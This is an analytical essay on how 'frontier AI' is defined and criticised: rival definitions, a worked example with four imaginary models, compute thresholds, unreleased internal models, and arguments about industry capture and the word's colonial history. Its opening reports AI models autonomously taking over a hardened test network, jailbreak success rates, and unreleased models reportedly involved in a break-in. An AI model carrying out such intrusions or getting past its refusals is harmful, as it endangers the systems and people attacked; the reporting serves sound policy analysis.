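The attacks were cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in that headline are evidently not the typical time.

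Several of the conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with their safeguards off, so we cannot infer from the results what a member of the public could do with the released versions. The network had automatic protection but no security staff watching it. It was small, had no real users and, unlike most organisations' networks today, did not rely on cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, Zorz notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. The test therefore establishes that these models can defeat serious defences by themselves, but not that they could bring down a bank or a power grid whose staff were actively defending it.

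The ability surprised AISI more than it surprised OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Eight months later two models had beaten the hardest simulation, and the speed of progress caught the institute off guard, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", which includes models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal.

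*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation published in September by the security company Irregular, was somewhat more reassuring. It found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI used different targets, so the two findings do not contradict each other. But an official who had seen only the September evaluation would have thought the model less dangerous.

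Irregular's figures are also relevant to the old argument about sudden jumps. On its individual tasks, GPT-6 Astra was only moderately better than GPT-5.6 Sol: average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, and hardly changed in evading detection. Yet on Zero Energy, one model always succeeded and the other always failed. A long chain of steps can produce this effect. If an attack takes 30 steps and any failure ends it, a model that manages each step 90% of the time will complete about 4% of its attacks, while one that manages each step 99% of the time will complete about 74%. In real attacks a model can try again after a failure, but the example shows how steady progress on small tasks can hide a large change in what a model can do overall.

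The events of 2026 thus support a modest version of the unexpected capabilities problem. OpenAI found Astra's ability by looking for it before release, as the July paper had recommended. But specialists who were looking for it still misjudged how fast it would arrive.

The deployment safety problem has shrunk but not gone away. OpenAI reported that in its own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. Refusals also don't stop attackers who never use the newest models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers in autumn 2026 were using cheap open models and illegally resold access.

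Zero Energy is strong evidence that governments need a way to single out certain models before release. One OpenAI model can take over a hardened network for a few hundred dollars, while an earlier one could not even enter it. Anyone deciding which models to test or protect from theft has to be able to distinguish between the two.

It is less clear that "frontier" is the right word for the distinction. British agencies use it. The National Cyber Security Centre writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in "frontier AI models" changes the risks for every organisation, and its website lists "Frontier AI" as a popular topic. But if the term means the best models of their time, GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably also a frontier model when it was new. OpenAI instead distinguishes the models by level of risk, rating GPT-5.6 Sol "High" and treating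 Astra as possibly "Critical". AISI could have chosen the same models and run the same test using either set of terms.

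## The criticism that the term is too vague

Whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still counts as a frontier model depends on whose definition you use. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that terms such as "frontier" and "foundation" are "vague and inconsistently defined", which makes them a poor basis for regulation.

The criticism that the term is too vague combines two complaints: people may use it in conflicting senses, and any one of those senses may be too imprecise to apply. A legislature can resolve the conflict by writing one definition into the law. Imprecision is harder to fix, because the drafters have to decide what they want the term to cover.

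### Five definitions

The Frontier Model Forum, the British government and two groups of researchers all defined the term between May and September 2023, and the Forum has since adopted a second definition. The Forum's first definition comes from its founders' joint announcement, which Google posted as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), and the second is on the Forum's website.

| Source | Key words of the definition | Kind |
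|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", and also different from other models | Relative |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities" | Risk-based |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | Relative |
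| UK government, September 2023 | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | Relative |
| Frontier Model Forum, later rule | outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" | Relative |

Taken literally, the Forum's first definition excludes every existing model. It requires a model to be more capable than the most advanced existing models, but a model that surpassed all the others would itself be the most advanced, and it cannot be more capable than itself.

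If the Forum was comparing new models with those already on the market, a model could qualify while its developer was still testing it but would stop qualifying on release. The Forum's membership rule, which required members to "develop and deploy" frontier models, would then have excluded all four founders. If "currently" instead meant July 2023, every later model that beat the best models available then would qualify permanently. The founders obviously meant something more sensible, probably the next generation of models, but they did not write it down.

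The British wording avoids the contradiction by adding "match or", but it doesn't specify how close a match has to be. The UK government's examples were the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. ChatGPT ran on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time, and the government's own discussion paper notes that GPT-3.5 did worse than most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. If both models matched the most advanced ones of the day, the standard for a match was loose.

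### Four imaginary models

An example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose that only four general-purpose models exist and that a single test measures their capability.

| Model | Score | Release | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 13 months ago | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| B | 75 | 6 months ago | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| C | 65 | 3 months ago | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| D | 85 | Unreleased | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

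The next table applies the five definitions, along with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues used as an illustration.

| Definition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues, by risk | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Presumably |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | No | Yes |
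| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| UK government | No | Only if D does not count | No | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, later rule | Yes, literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same industry body's two definitions give a class with no members and a class with four.

To apply Shevlane and colleagues' definition, you first have to decide which models are "the most capable existing" ones. If they are the three on the market, their average score is about 67, so B is above it and C is within two points of it. If they are B and D, the average is 80, and whether B's 75 is close enough is debatable. The definition also requires a frontier model to differ from the others in scale, design or mix of abilities, and the table covers only scale. D qualifies on any reading because it has the highest score and used two and a half times as much compute as B.

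A single score is itself a simplification. Shevlane and colleagues admitted in a footnote that measuring "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them. Suppose B's 75 is the average of 90 in programming and 60 in biology, while C's 65 is the average of 50 and 80. If biology counts for three-quarters of the total, B falls to 67.5 and C rises to 72.5, which puts C ahead of B.

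The facts given are almost no help in determining which models qualify under the risk-based definition. A model that scores 60 overall might be able to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, while one that scores 85 might not. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough, so D presumably qualifies, but they conceded that it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous."

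The compute threshold gives a definite answer for every model, and B falls a fifth short of it, but this doesn't show whether D is more dangerous than B. The paper offered 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of where a threshold might lie, and as a level below which a regulator might exempt models altogether, but did not recommend it as the definition.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's later rule, B, C and D all qualify because they beat A, the only model that has been out for a year. C qualifies even though B was released earlier and scored ten points higher. The Forum deliberately made the rule broad to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. A model can also qualify through either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A is presumably meant to serve only as the standard for the others, but the rule compares each model with all *other* year-old models, and in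 A's case there are none. Taken literally, the rule always admits the best of the year-old models.

The Forum applies this rule only to membership questions. Otherwise it uses "frontier AI" broadly to mean state-of-the-art general-purpose models, a definition that would probably exclude A and C. The Forum therefore uses the term in two senses on the same web page, though it explains why.

### Classes that grow and classes that move on

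If nobody releases a model for the next six months, B will be a year old, and the Forum's rule will require a model to score above 75. A and C will no longer qualify as frontier models, even though C will be only nine months old and will work just as it did before.

Every relative definition comes to cover different models in this way as better ones appear. Some model is always the best, so the class would have members even if all AI models were harmless, and older models leave it even if they are still dangerous. This is awkward for a safety rule, because GPT-6 Astra will still be able to break into a hardened company network after several models have surpassed it, and by then it may be cheap enough for many more people to use.

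If "frontier AI" is defined by risk, models stay in the class as long as they are dangerous, and the class can grow without limit. Anderljung and colleagues expected better algorithms to bring more models in, by letting developers build dangerous ones with less compute. They also thought better defences in society could make a once-dangerous model safe enough to leave out. If thousands of developers could one day build a model that helps with biological weapons, all their models would be "frontier AI" by the July definition, even though "frontier" doesn't normally describe something so common.

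In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) quantified a similar contrast between fixed compute thresholds, which governments use as a rough proxy for risk, and a threshold set relative to the largest training run. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among larger and smaller models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

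In April 2025, about 30 public models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP and two had passed 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning expected these totals to reach about 165 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 (45 to 148) by the end of 2028. A moving threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would cover only about 14 to 16 models a year. This annual count is not directly comparable with the running totals, but in the forecast the annual number of models above a fixed threshold also rises every year, while the number above the moving one stays roughly level. Kumar and Manning's database covers only notable models, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

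A regulator with a fixed staff would prefer the moving threshold because it limits how many models the staff must review, but someone worried about biological weapons would object that a model doesn't become safer when a rival trains a larger one.

A definition can also make frontier status permanent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) counts a model as frontier if it scores higher on the ECI, an index of capability, than every model released before it. By that test, B has been a frontier model since its release and will remain one, while C has never qualified. But for another purpose, the same paper compares a model only with its own company's earlier releases, so C could qualify if its developer had released nothing better before it.

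The choice of which frontier model to compare against can change a measurement. To judge whether AI had begun to speed up AI research, the paper measured how quickly Anthropic's frontier models were improving when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. The pace was about 54 points a year when measured from the frontier model just before Mythos Preview, and about 44 when measured from Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier frontier model. Both figures were below the paper's threshold for concern, but in a closer case the choice of starting model could have determined whether the pace crossed it.

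### Models that outsiders cannot see

Much of the trouble in the example comes from D, which exists but has no users outside its developer. In August 2026 Anthropic described a real model of this kind, an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily for programming and generating data. The company called it one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it.

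By November the gap had apparently widened. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Her article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all. Mills gives no test scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. But some public evidence of what these models can do comes from an Anthropic mathematician, who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

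Anyone who measures the frontier by released models will therefore place it too low. In the example, an official listing today's most advanced models would name B, with 75, when the real leader has 85. The Forum's later rule would still count D as a frontier model, but its threshold would stay at B's 75 if the leading companies stopped releasing models. A small developer that eventually reached 76 would then have a frontier model, in the same class as D and whatever D's developer had built since.

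If unreleased models counted, B's developer might be unable to tell whether B was close to the frontier, because a competitor was keeping D's score secret. A legal duty could hardly depend on a fact that the company bound by it cannot discover.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes that independent auditors check leading developers' safety claims. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". If only released models count, even A qualifies, since its score was the best on the market until B appeared six months ago. If unreleased models count and the leading company is more than a year ahead of its own products, the best model on the market would fall outside the definition.

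This matters less for their proposal than it would for a rule about single models. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, so the definition only needs to identify the right companies. Ball, who also favoured regulating companies, doubted that "the model" would remain a clear unit, because researchers were working on systems that keep changing after release as they learn.

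Internal models can also do harm. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Compute thresholds as a way out

A compute threshold is easier to apply, because a developer knows how much compute it has used whether or not it releases the model. It can also estimate the figure before training starts, as the July proposals required. In an appendix on legal definitions, Anderljung and colleagues added that a good definition should be precise, easy to understand and apply, and flexible enough to allow for technical progress, and should cover all the models that need regulation and no others.

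"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, describes compute thresholds as simple and objective, but says they would go out of date because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. The UK government cited research suggesting that such improvements had roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match an old 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a threshold adjusted to keep pace would cover all four models in the example. The paper suggests lowering the threshold by a formula, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. It also identifies a loophole in which one developer publishes a model just below the threshold and somebody else trains it further until it is above.

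Another option in the appendix would regulate only models that developers expect to be more capable than the best model that tests have shown to be safe. If a regulator had cleared only model A, the rules would cover B, C and D. Once it had cleared B, they would cover only D. The class would therefore shrink as knowledge improved. But it is hard to predict before training which of two models will be more capable, because one may use more compute and the other better data or a new algorithm. The authors found none of the options fully satisfying, though they were optimistic that a precise enough definition was possible.

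Later writers criticized the use of compute more strongly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Rules based on such indirect measures easily stop serving their purpose. People also start adjusting their behavior to a threshold once it has legal consequences. A company could, for instance, stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put its remaining effort into methods that the threshold does not count.

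Gupta and colleagues objected that American thresholds missed the models people were worried about. They collected compute estimates for nine well-known models of the time, and none reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest was Google's Gemini 1.5, at 5 × 10²⁵. They also showed that a small model can beat a large one. On a test of picking out objects in pictures, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. This is a fair reason not to equate size with ability, but it has little bearing on the definitions in the first table, because those cover general models and it is widely accepted that a specialised model can beat a larger one at its own task.

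The fullest comparison of thresholds is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote at the governor's request. They considered thresholds based on the developer's size, the model's cost, its performance on tests, and its effects once people use it. They thought developer size a poor choice because small companies can build very influential models. Tests of dangerous abilities and measures of actual impact come closest to what regulators care about, but test results arrive only after training, and impact becomes visible only after release. Training compute is known early but is a much weaker guide to abilities and impact, and it leaves out the growing share of computation that models use when answering questions. The report concludes that regulators should not rely on compute alone, and that it works best as an easy first filter to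 find models that deserve a closer look.

I find a compute threshold most convincing as a filter for deciding which models to test. For the four models, 10²⁶ FLOP would be too high, since it would leave B untested. With a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both B and D would be tested, and the tests could then show which was dangerous.

Even as a filter, a compute threshold depends on honest reporting. Gupta and colleagues noted that most leading developers do not publish the compute they use, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) observes that the parameter counts of current frontier models are mostly undisclosed too. Outsiders have to rely on estimates, so it can be uncertain whether a model meets even a precisely defined threshold.

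### How much confusion there is

The best-known evidence that definitions are inconsistent is a table in which Gupta and colleagues compared seven papers, bills and regulations. The European Union's compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while most of the American documents use 10²⁶. The White House's 2023 executive order refers to more than 10 billion parameters, and the EU to more than 1 billion. Several documents require "large" amounts of training data without defining the word.

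The table is weaker evidence against "frontier" than it looks, because it also covers the terms "foundation", "dual-use" and "general purpose". Four of the seven documents use "frontier", and the table lists 10²⁶ FLOP for all four, although it also lists 10²⁵ for one. Part of that agreement is an error, because the table gives 10²⁶ FLOP as part of Anderljung and colleagues' definition, when they had only mentioned it as an example. The comparison does show that governments disagreed about where to draw the line, but they would have had to draw one whatever term they used.

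Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published a draft report in California in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, mainly from universities, businesses and civil society groups. Some respondents were confused by the use of several closely related terms, including "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence", while others liked the finer distinctions. The summary of the responses does not give numbers for either group, so it is hard to know how common the confusion was, but people who volunteer comments on a technical report are probably better informed than most.

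The final report describes frontier models only as the most capable foundation models, which evidently covers a wide range. Its eight examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3.

More recent definitions have not converged. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* defined frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for parameters or compute. The definition covers models at the frontier "in general-purpose or specialized domains", as well as agents, groups of agents and robots built on such models. AlphaFold would presumably qualify, although the UK government specifically excluded it from the scope of its 2023 paper. So would whichever model was the best in the world at chemistry.

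The boundary in this version also depends on a model's tools, permissions and surroundings. The same model might count as frontier AI when it controls a company's network but not when it can only chat. This makes sense as an account of risk, since a model with more access can do more damage, but the definition is nearly circular because it explains "frontier AI" as AI at the frontier. Two regulators could apply it in good faith and produce quite different lists.

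### Replies to the criticism

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism in their July paper. They called frontier AI "a dynamic category", acknowledged that their definition was not precise enough for regulation, and said it was not their role to determine exactly which models the rules should cover. Some of them preferred a relative definition, based on whether a developer was trying to create new and broad capabilities. Such a definition could cover models that use more training compute than any system already in use. In the example, it would cover only D, and nobody would have to assess D's dangers first.

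It is therefore unfair to criticise the July wording as failed legal drafting. The July paper used it to explain why some models might need special rules, and left the drafting for later. Anderljung and at least three co-authors also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which uses a one-year rule. Contributing to that many-author paper does not imply agreement with all of it, but they were evidently willing to work with a different definition for a different purpose.

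A statute can handle a vague term by describing the class in general words and letting an agency set the technical details, which the agency can update more easily than a legislature can amend the law. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the American executive order of 2023 worked roughly this way, with a broad description based on risk and a compute threshold that applied until officials wrote something better. Officials still face the hard choice of which models to cover, but they can revise it.

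A bolder reply is that some looseness is useful. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley. Professional biologists, amateur naturalists, trappers and university administrators all helped to build its collection, though they wanted different things from it. They cooperated partly through what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, things that several groups can share while each understands them in its own way. The amateurs' maps of California, for example, showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both groups recognised the same outline of the state. A boundary object is loosely defined when groups share it and becomes more exact when one group uses it for its own work.

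"Frontier AI" fits this description fairly well. The Forum uses a 12-month rule to choose members, and Brundage and colleagues use a one-year rule to decide whom to audit. Each rule is reasonably exact for its purpose, and people from both groups can discuss frontier AI without first settling whether A belongs to it. The World Internet Conference's contributors included people from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and the safety organisation SaferAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked in 2023 for proof that OpenAI coined the term, was one of the project's three leaders. Such a varied group would probably have struggled to agree on a threshold in FLOP.

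This interpretation is only plausible, though. The same people might have cooperated just as well under another loose name, and nobody has compared the two. The argument also applies much better to meetings and research programmes than to laws. A company that has trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs to know whether it must register it, and a term that each side understands differently will lead to a dispute. Even the museum needed more than shared outlines. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, gave his collectors strict instructions for labelling each specimen and recording where they had found it, because otherwise the biologists could not have used the specimens.

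## The criticism that the term flatters the AI industry

In October 2023, Jack Stilgoe complained that the British government had taken the phrase "frontier AI" from the AI industry. His objection is to the term's origin, so an agreed definition would not answer it.

Critics who think the term flatters the industry make two different arguments. The first is that a government that adopts the companies' word also adopts their view of the problem. The second is that "frontier" recalls the settlement of the American West, and some writers think this glorifies the companies and excuses what they do. The arguments are independent, because the first would apply to any term the companies coined and the second would apply to "frontier" no matter who coined it.

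### Whose word, whose problem

Stilgoe was answering a post in which the British technology department hoped for a "global consensus on the risks of Frontier AI". Nerlich records his reply that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary" and that people's "actual hopes and fears" deserved the attention instead. She also lists topics that he and others planned to discuss at a fringe event the day before the summit, including the climate, policing and borders, workers' rights, education and privacy. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, saw no evidence of a threat to humanity's existence, but said that systems already used by police forces, employers and airports had turned out to be inaccurate and prejudiced. Scholars such as Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have also criticised talk of existential risk, and Oimann, Chomanski and Prunkl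 (2025) observe that such criticism has appeared particularly in the popular media.

Calling these risks "mostly imaginary" now looks wrong for cyberattacks, since GPT-6 Astra can break into a hardened network. But the complaint about the agenda may still hold, because attention to one real risk can crowd out attention to another.

Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticized the summit as a whole rather than its vocabulary. She thought it reflected "a complete industry capture of this conversation." If companies set the tone, she argued, calling for regulation is not enough, because the regulation will entrench them further.

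The fullest version of the argument is *'Frontier AI,' Power, and the Public Interest* (2024), by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues. They observed that officials in late 2023 kept describing frontier AI as a turning point in history that could bring enormous public benefit or irreparable harm. The results were much more modest: voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct, and national safety institutes with few powers. Much of the summit dealt with unexpected abilities and testing before release, but Leslie and colleagues thought the questions about power went deeper. They asked who decides when and where companies build and release these systems, who controls the means of producing them, and who gains or loses. They proposed treating AI as a global public utility under democratic control.

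This makes the argument specific about what the term might lead officials to overlook. An official whose subject is "frontier AI" will naturally ask what the models can do and how to test them, but may not ask who owns them.

It is less clear that the word was responsible. The British taskforce turned to safety research before it took the name "frontier", though officials were already using the word for the summit. The government's definition of 26 September is a better test of the word's influence. Officials chose wording close to the Frontier Model Forum's, which did not mention danger, but they still wrote mainly about dangerous capabilities.

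Other terms have changed greatly in meaning since they were first used. Popular accounts trace "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's false statements, to a 2015 blog post by a founding member of OpenAI. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) reports that computer scientists had introduced the term several times before that, and that in image processing it meant output that was literally false but sometimes useful. Nobody could have predicted today's usage from the term's origin.

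Critics of the AI industry can also use its term. Konwinski (2026) calls the companies "frontier labs" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, which criticised Anthropic in July 2026 for altering a model's behaviour without informing users. Anthropic reversed the change, but Konwinski objected to the company ever having thought the decision was its own to make. He argued that an institution that controls access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder.

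A simpler explanation for governments' deference is that they need the companies. *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (Oxford Political Review, 2025) describes a vicious cycle in which the state outsources its work and then depends on the contractors. Its British examples are the Post Office's Horizon scandal and the troubled digitalisation of the courts. In AI, a few firms also own the computing power and much of the data. *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (Myers West, 2024) traces their influence to similar sources and adds their control of labour. A minister who depends on these companies has to listen to them, whatever he calls their products. AI Now's later report, *A Roadmap for Action*, advises campaigners to make AI "a fight about power, not progress", and they would need to do so just as much if everyone said "foundation model" instead of "frontier AI".

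A better reason to think the term suits the companies is that it compliments them even when a government uses it to single them out for special rules. Under a relative definition, a frontier developer is one of the best in the world. The EU's category of "high-risk" AI systems has no such appeal, and companies would be unlikely to name an industry group after it. They evidently liked "frontier", since the founders of the Frontier Model Forum chose the word for themselves just after researchers had proposed regulating frontier AI. This doesn't prove that the word changed any rule.

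*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* warned that using the term "frontier AI" might make people seem more sympathetic to the AI industry, because the industry had settled on it.

### From Turner's West to the electronic frontier

In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that westward settlement explained most of what was distinctive about the United States, from its form of government to its national character. According to *Explaining the emergence of land-use frontiers* (2024), Turner held that settlers made an uncooperative nature liveable and that each wave of expansion made life back east more democratic. Scholars have since largely criticised the thesis. One of their main objections is that Turner falsely pictured the land as "empty" or "unused", which helped to justify colonisation and the eviction of the people who lived there.

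Americans kept using the word "frontier" long after the land had been settled. The engineer Vannevar Bush called science an "endless frontier" in 1945, John F. Kennedy named his political programme the New Frontier, and *Star Trek* called space "the final frontier". More recently, members of Congress proposed an Endless Frontier Act to fund research. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* cites Kennedy's slogan and this bill as evidence that "frontier" is popular in Washington, at least among Democrats. Bush and the bill's sponsors were asking for public money, so the metaphor has helped government programmes as well as private fortunes.

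Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think the word "frontier" has a dark past that the AI industry is repeating. Their February 2024 essay draws on the New Western History, a movement that gained strength in the 1980s under scholars such as Patricia Nelson Limerick. These historians argued that white settlers used the idea of the frontier to justify subjugating other people and to keep their own advantage. Theodore Roosevelt, for example, wrote explicitly that the frontier and white supremacy justified expansion, including across the Pacific.

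Schneier and Sanders call this kind of justification a "permission structure" and see one forming around AI. In the 1840s, gold miners in California trespassed on public land, yet the authorities let them claim the minerals they found and even exploit the water rights. AI companies similarly trained their models on copyrighted work without a tested legal basis, and they had faced no significant penalty when the essay appeared. Some self-driving car developers had tried to skip the permit process and had faked demonstrations of their vehicles' abilities. The essay also describes a national version of this attitude, in which Americans who believe their country is exceptional feel free to ignore rules that bind everyone else.

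In the other half of the essay, Schneier and Sanders write that growth on a frontier burdens other people, even though it seems free because there is always more land. OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, which meant constantly reading about murder, rape and child abuse. Companies can also run data centres on cheap fossil fuels and leave the public to support workers displaced by automation. Schneier and Sanders limit the comparison, saying that low wages for this work are not equivalent to slavery and that building an AI app is not the same as the gold rush.

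Jacobin, which first published the essay, ran a less careful summary above it, alleging that big technology companies have used the image of the frontiersman to declare themselves "accountable to no one and no law". The essay itself quotes no AI company doing this. The only technologist it quotes on frontiers is John Perry Barlow, who helped to found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties organisation. Barlow wrote of cyberspace that "Unlike previous frontiers, this one has no end".

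Schneier and Sanders do not ask anyone to stop using the word, and at one point they write of "modern frontier AI models" in the ordinary sense. They want better conditions for data workers, a publicly run alternative to corporate AI, perhaps a cap on corporate profits, and a minimum standard of regulation across countries. In July 2026 they were still arguing, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), that the companies had too much power, and they worried that protests over data centres might obscure this.

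The demand to drop the term comes from Gina Helfrich, who argues that it causes harm. The full title of her article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024), includes the recommendation that "we should reject so-called 'frontier AI'". Harm is a more serious charge than vagueness, because a new definition will not help if the word itself does the damage.

Helfrich's article has had little visible effect on people who write about AI governance professionally. Schuett cites it in the published version of his paper on internal audit, where he notes in one sentence that the term has attracted criticism. He doesn't answer the criticism, and he uses the term throughout the paper.

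### Which steps need evidence

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* agrees with the critics that terms and metaphors can strongly affect policy agendas, but this does not show that "frontier" has done so. The argument for rejecting the term because of its history has several steps, which need different kinds of support.

| Step | What would support it | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Americans used the idea of the frontier to justify taking land and subjugating people | History | Well supported |
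| People who read "frontier AI" think of that history | Evidence about readers | Plausible for some readers |
| The association makes them more tolerant of rule-breaking by AI companies | Evidence about readers and policy | Schneier and Sanders argue by analogy |
| The word hides costs that another term would reveal | A comparison between terms | The essay compares no terms |
| People should avoid a word with this past, whatever its effects | Values | A matter of judgement |

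The second step is harder than it looks, because "frontier" has two senses. When Schneier and Sanders describe AI as "the next frontier of humanity", they mean a territory people are about to enter. The policy term refers to models at the leading edge of a technology. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s examples of this sense include the guided missiles of 1955 and a 2018 tweet, with no obvious connection to settlers, that recommends "frontier technologies" such as blockchain and biometrics for problems of health and development.

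The senses are related, though. Nerlich connects the dictionary's meaning to the American mythology of the Wild West, and the diagram by Shevlane and colleagues, in which developers push the frontier outwards, could also describe settlers. Readers who know the history may therefore still see the older image. Knowing how many of them do would require evidence about readers, which Turner's writing doesn't provide.

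People can also reject Turner's history and still use the word "frontier". *Explaining the emergence of land-use frontiers* calls the idea of empty land erroneous and harmful, but uses the word in its own title. The colonial association ought to be strongest in research on land, yet even there scholars criticise the myth and continue to use the term.

The essay's own examples suggest that companies break rules with or without the metaphor. Uber and Airbnb ignored or got around local laws on taxis and hotels, and this had no obvious connection to calling their business a frontier. They stood to make a great deal of money, and Schneier and Sanders themselves blame "outsize profits" for warping people's priorities. If money is enough to explain the behaviour, the word may have no effect on it.

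Legislators use the word in a way that fits the theory badly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, refers to "frontier AI laws", which cover catastrophic risks, meaning mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage. If the word gave companies permission to break rules, it would be odd for it to become the usual name for rules about them. Critics can reply that these laws do little about discrimination or surveillance, which fall under other laws on how people use AI. But that is an objection to what the category covers, and it would apply equally if the name were blander.

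The argument about hidden costs has a similar weakness. "Frontier model" gives no information about Kenyan data workers, but neither does "foundation model" or "large language model". A critic who blames "frontier" would have to show that it hides more than the alternatives do, for example because it makes people think of adventure. The colonial criticism of AI is also older than the policy term. *Decolonial AI* (2020) used the phrase "algorithmic coloniality" for the way algorithms affect the allocation of resources, political behaviour and existing discrimination, and it argued that nobody can discuss AI and inequality properly without history. That criticism doesn't depend on the word "frontier" and would still apply if people stopped using it.

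The remaining argument is about values. Someone might think it wrong to name a technology after the dispossession of Native Americans even if the term misleads no reader and weakens no rule. Experiments cannot refute this objection, but it would also apply to the Electronic Frontier Foundation and to every scientist who has written about the frontiers of physics. A person who accepts those names needs another reason to object to "frontier AI". The most likely reason is that in AI the word benefits powerful companies, which is again an argument about its effects.

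### Praise and warning in one word

Nerlich compares "frontier AI" to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. The term can suggest innovative and pioneering technology or a possible threat to humanity's existence. The July 2023 definition used the threatening sense, and some of the press followed. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, an Associated Press report in The Star, *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023), called frontier AI "the latest buzzword" as concern grew about its dangers. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit used both senses. It mainly discussed risk but also listed economically useful tasks that frontier AI could perform.

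Even the industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, uses the term when discussing danger, which is hard to read as straightforward self-praise. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says that one way to set a safety threshold is to describe how a malicious user might cause an unacceptable outcome with a frontier model, and then test whether access to the model would make that possible.

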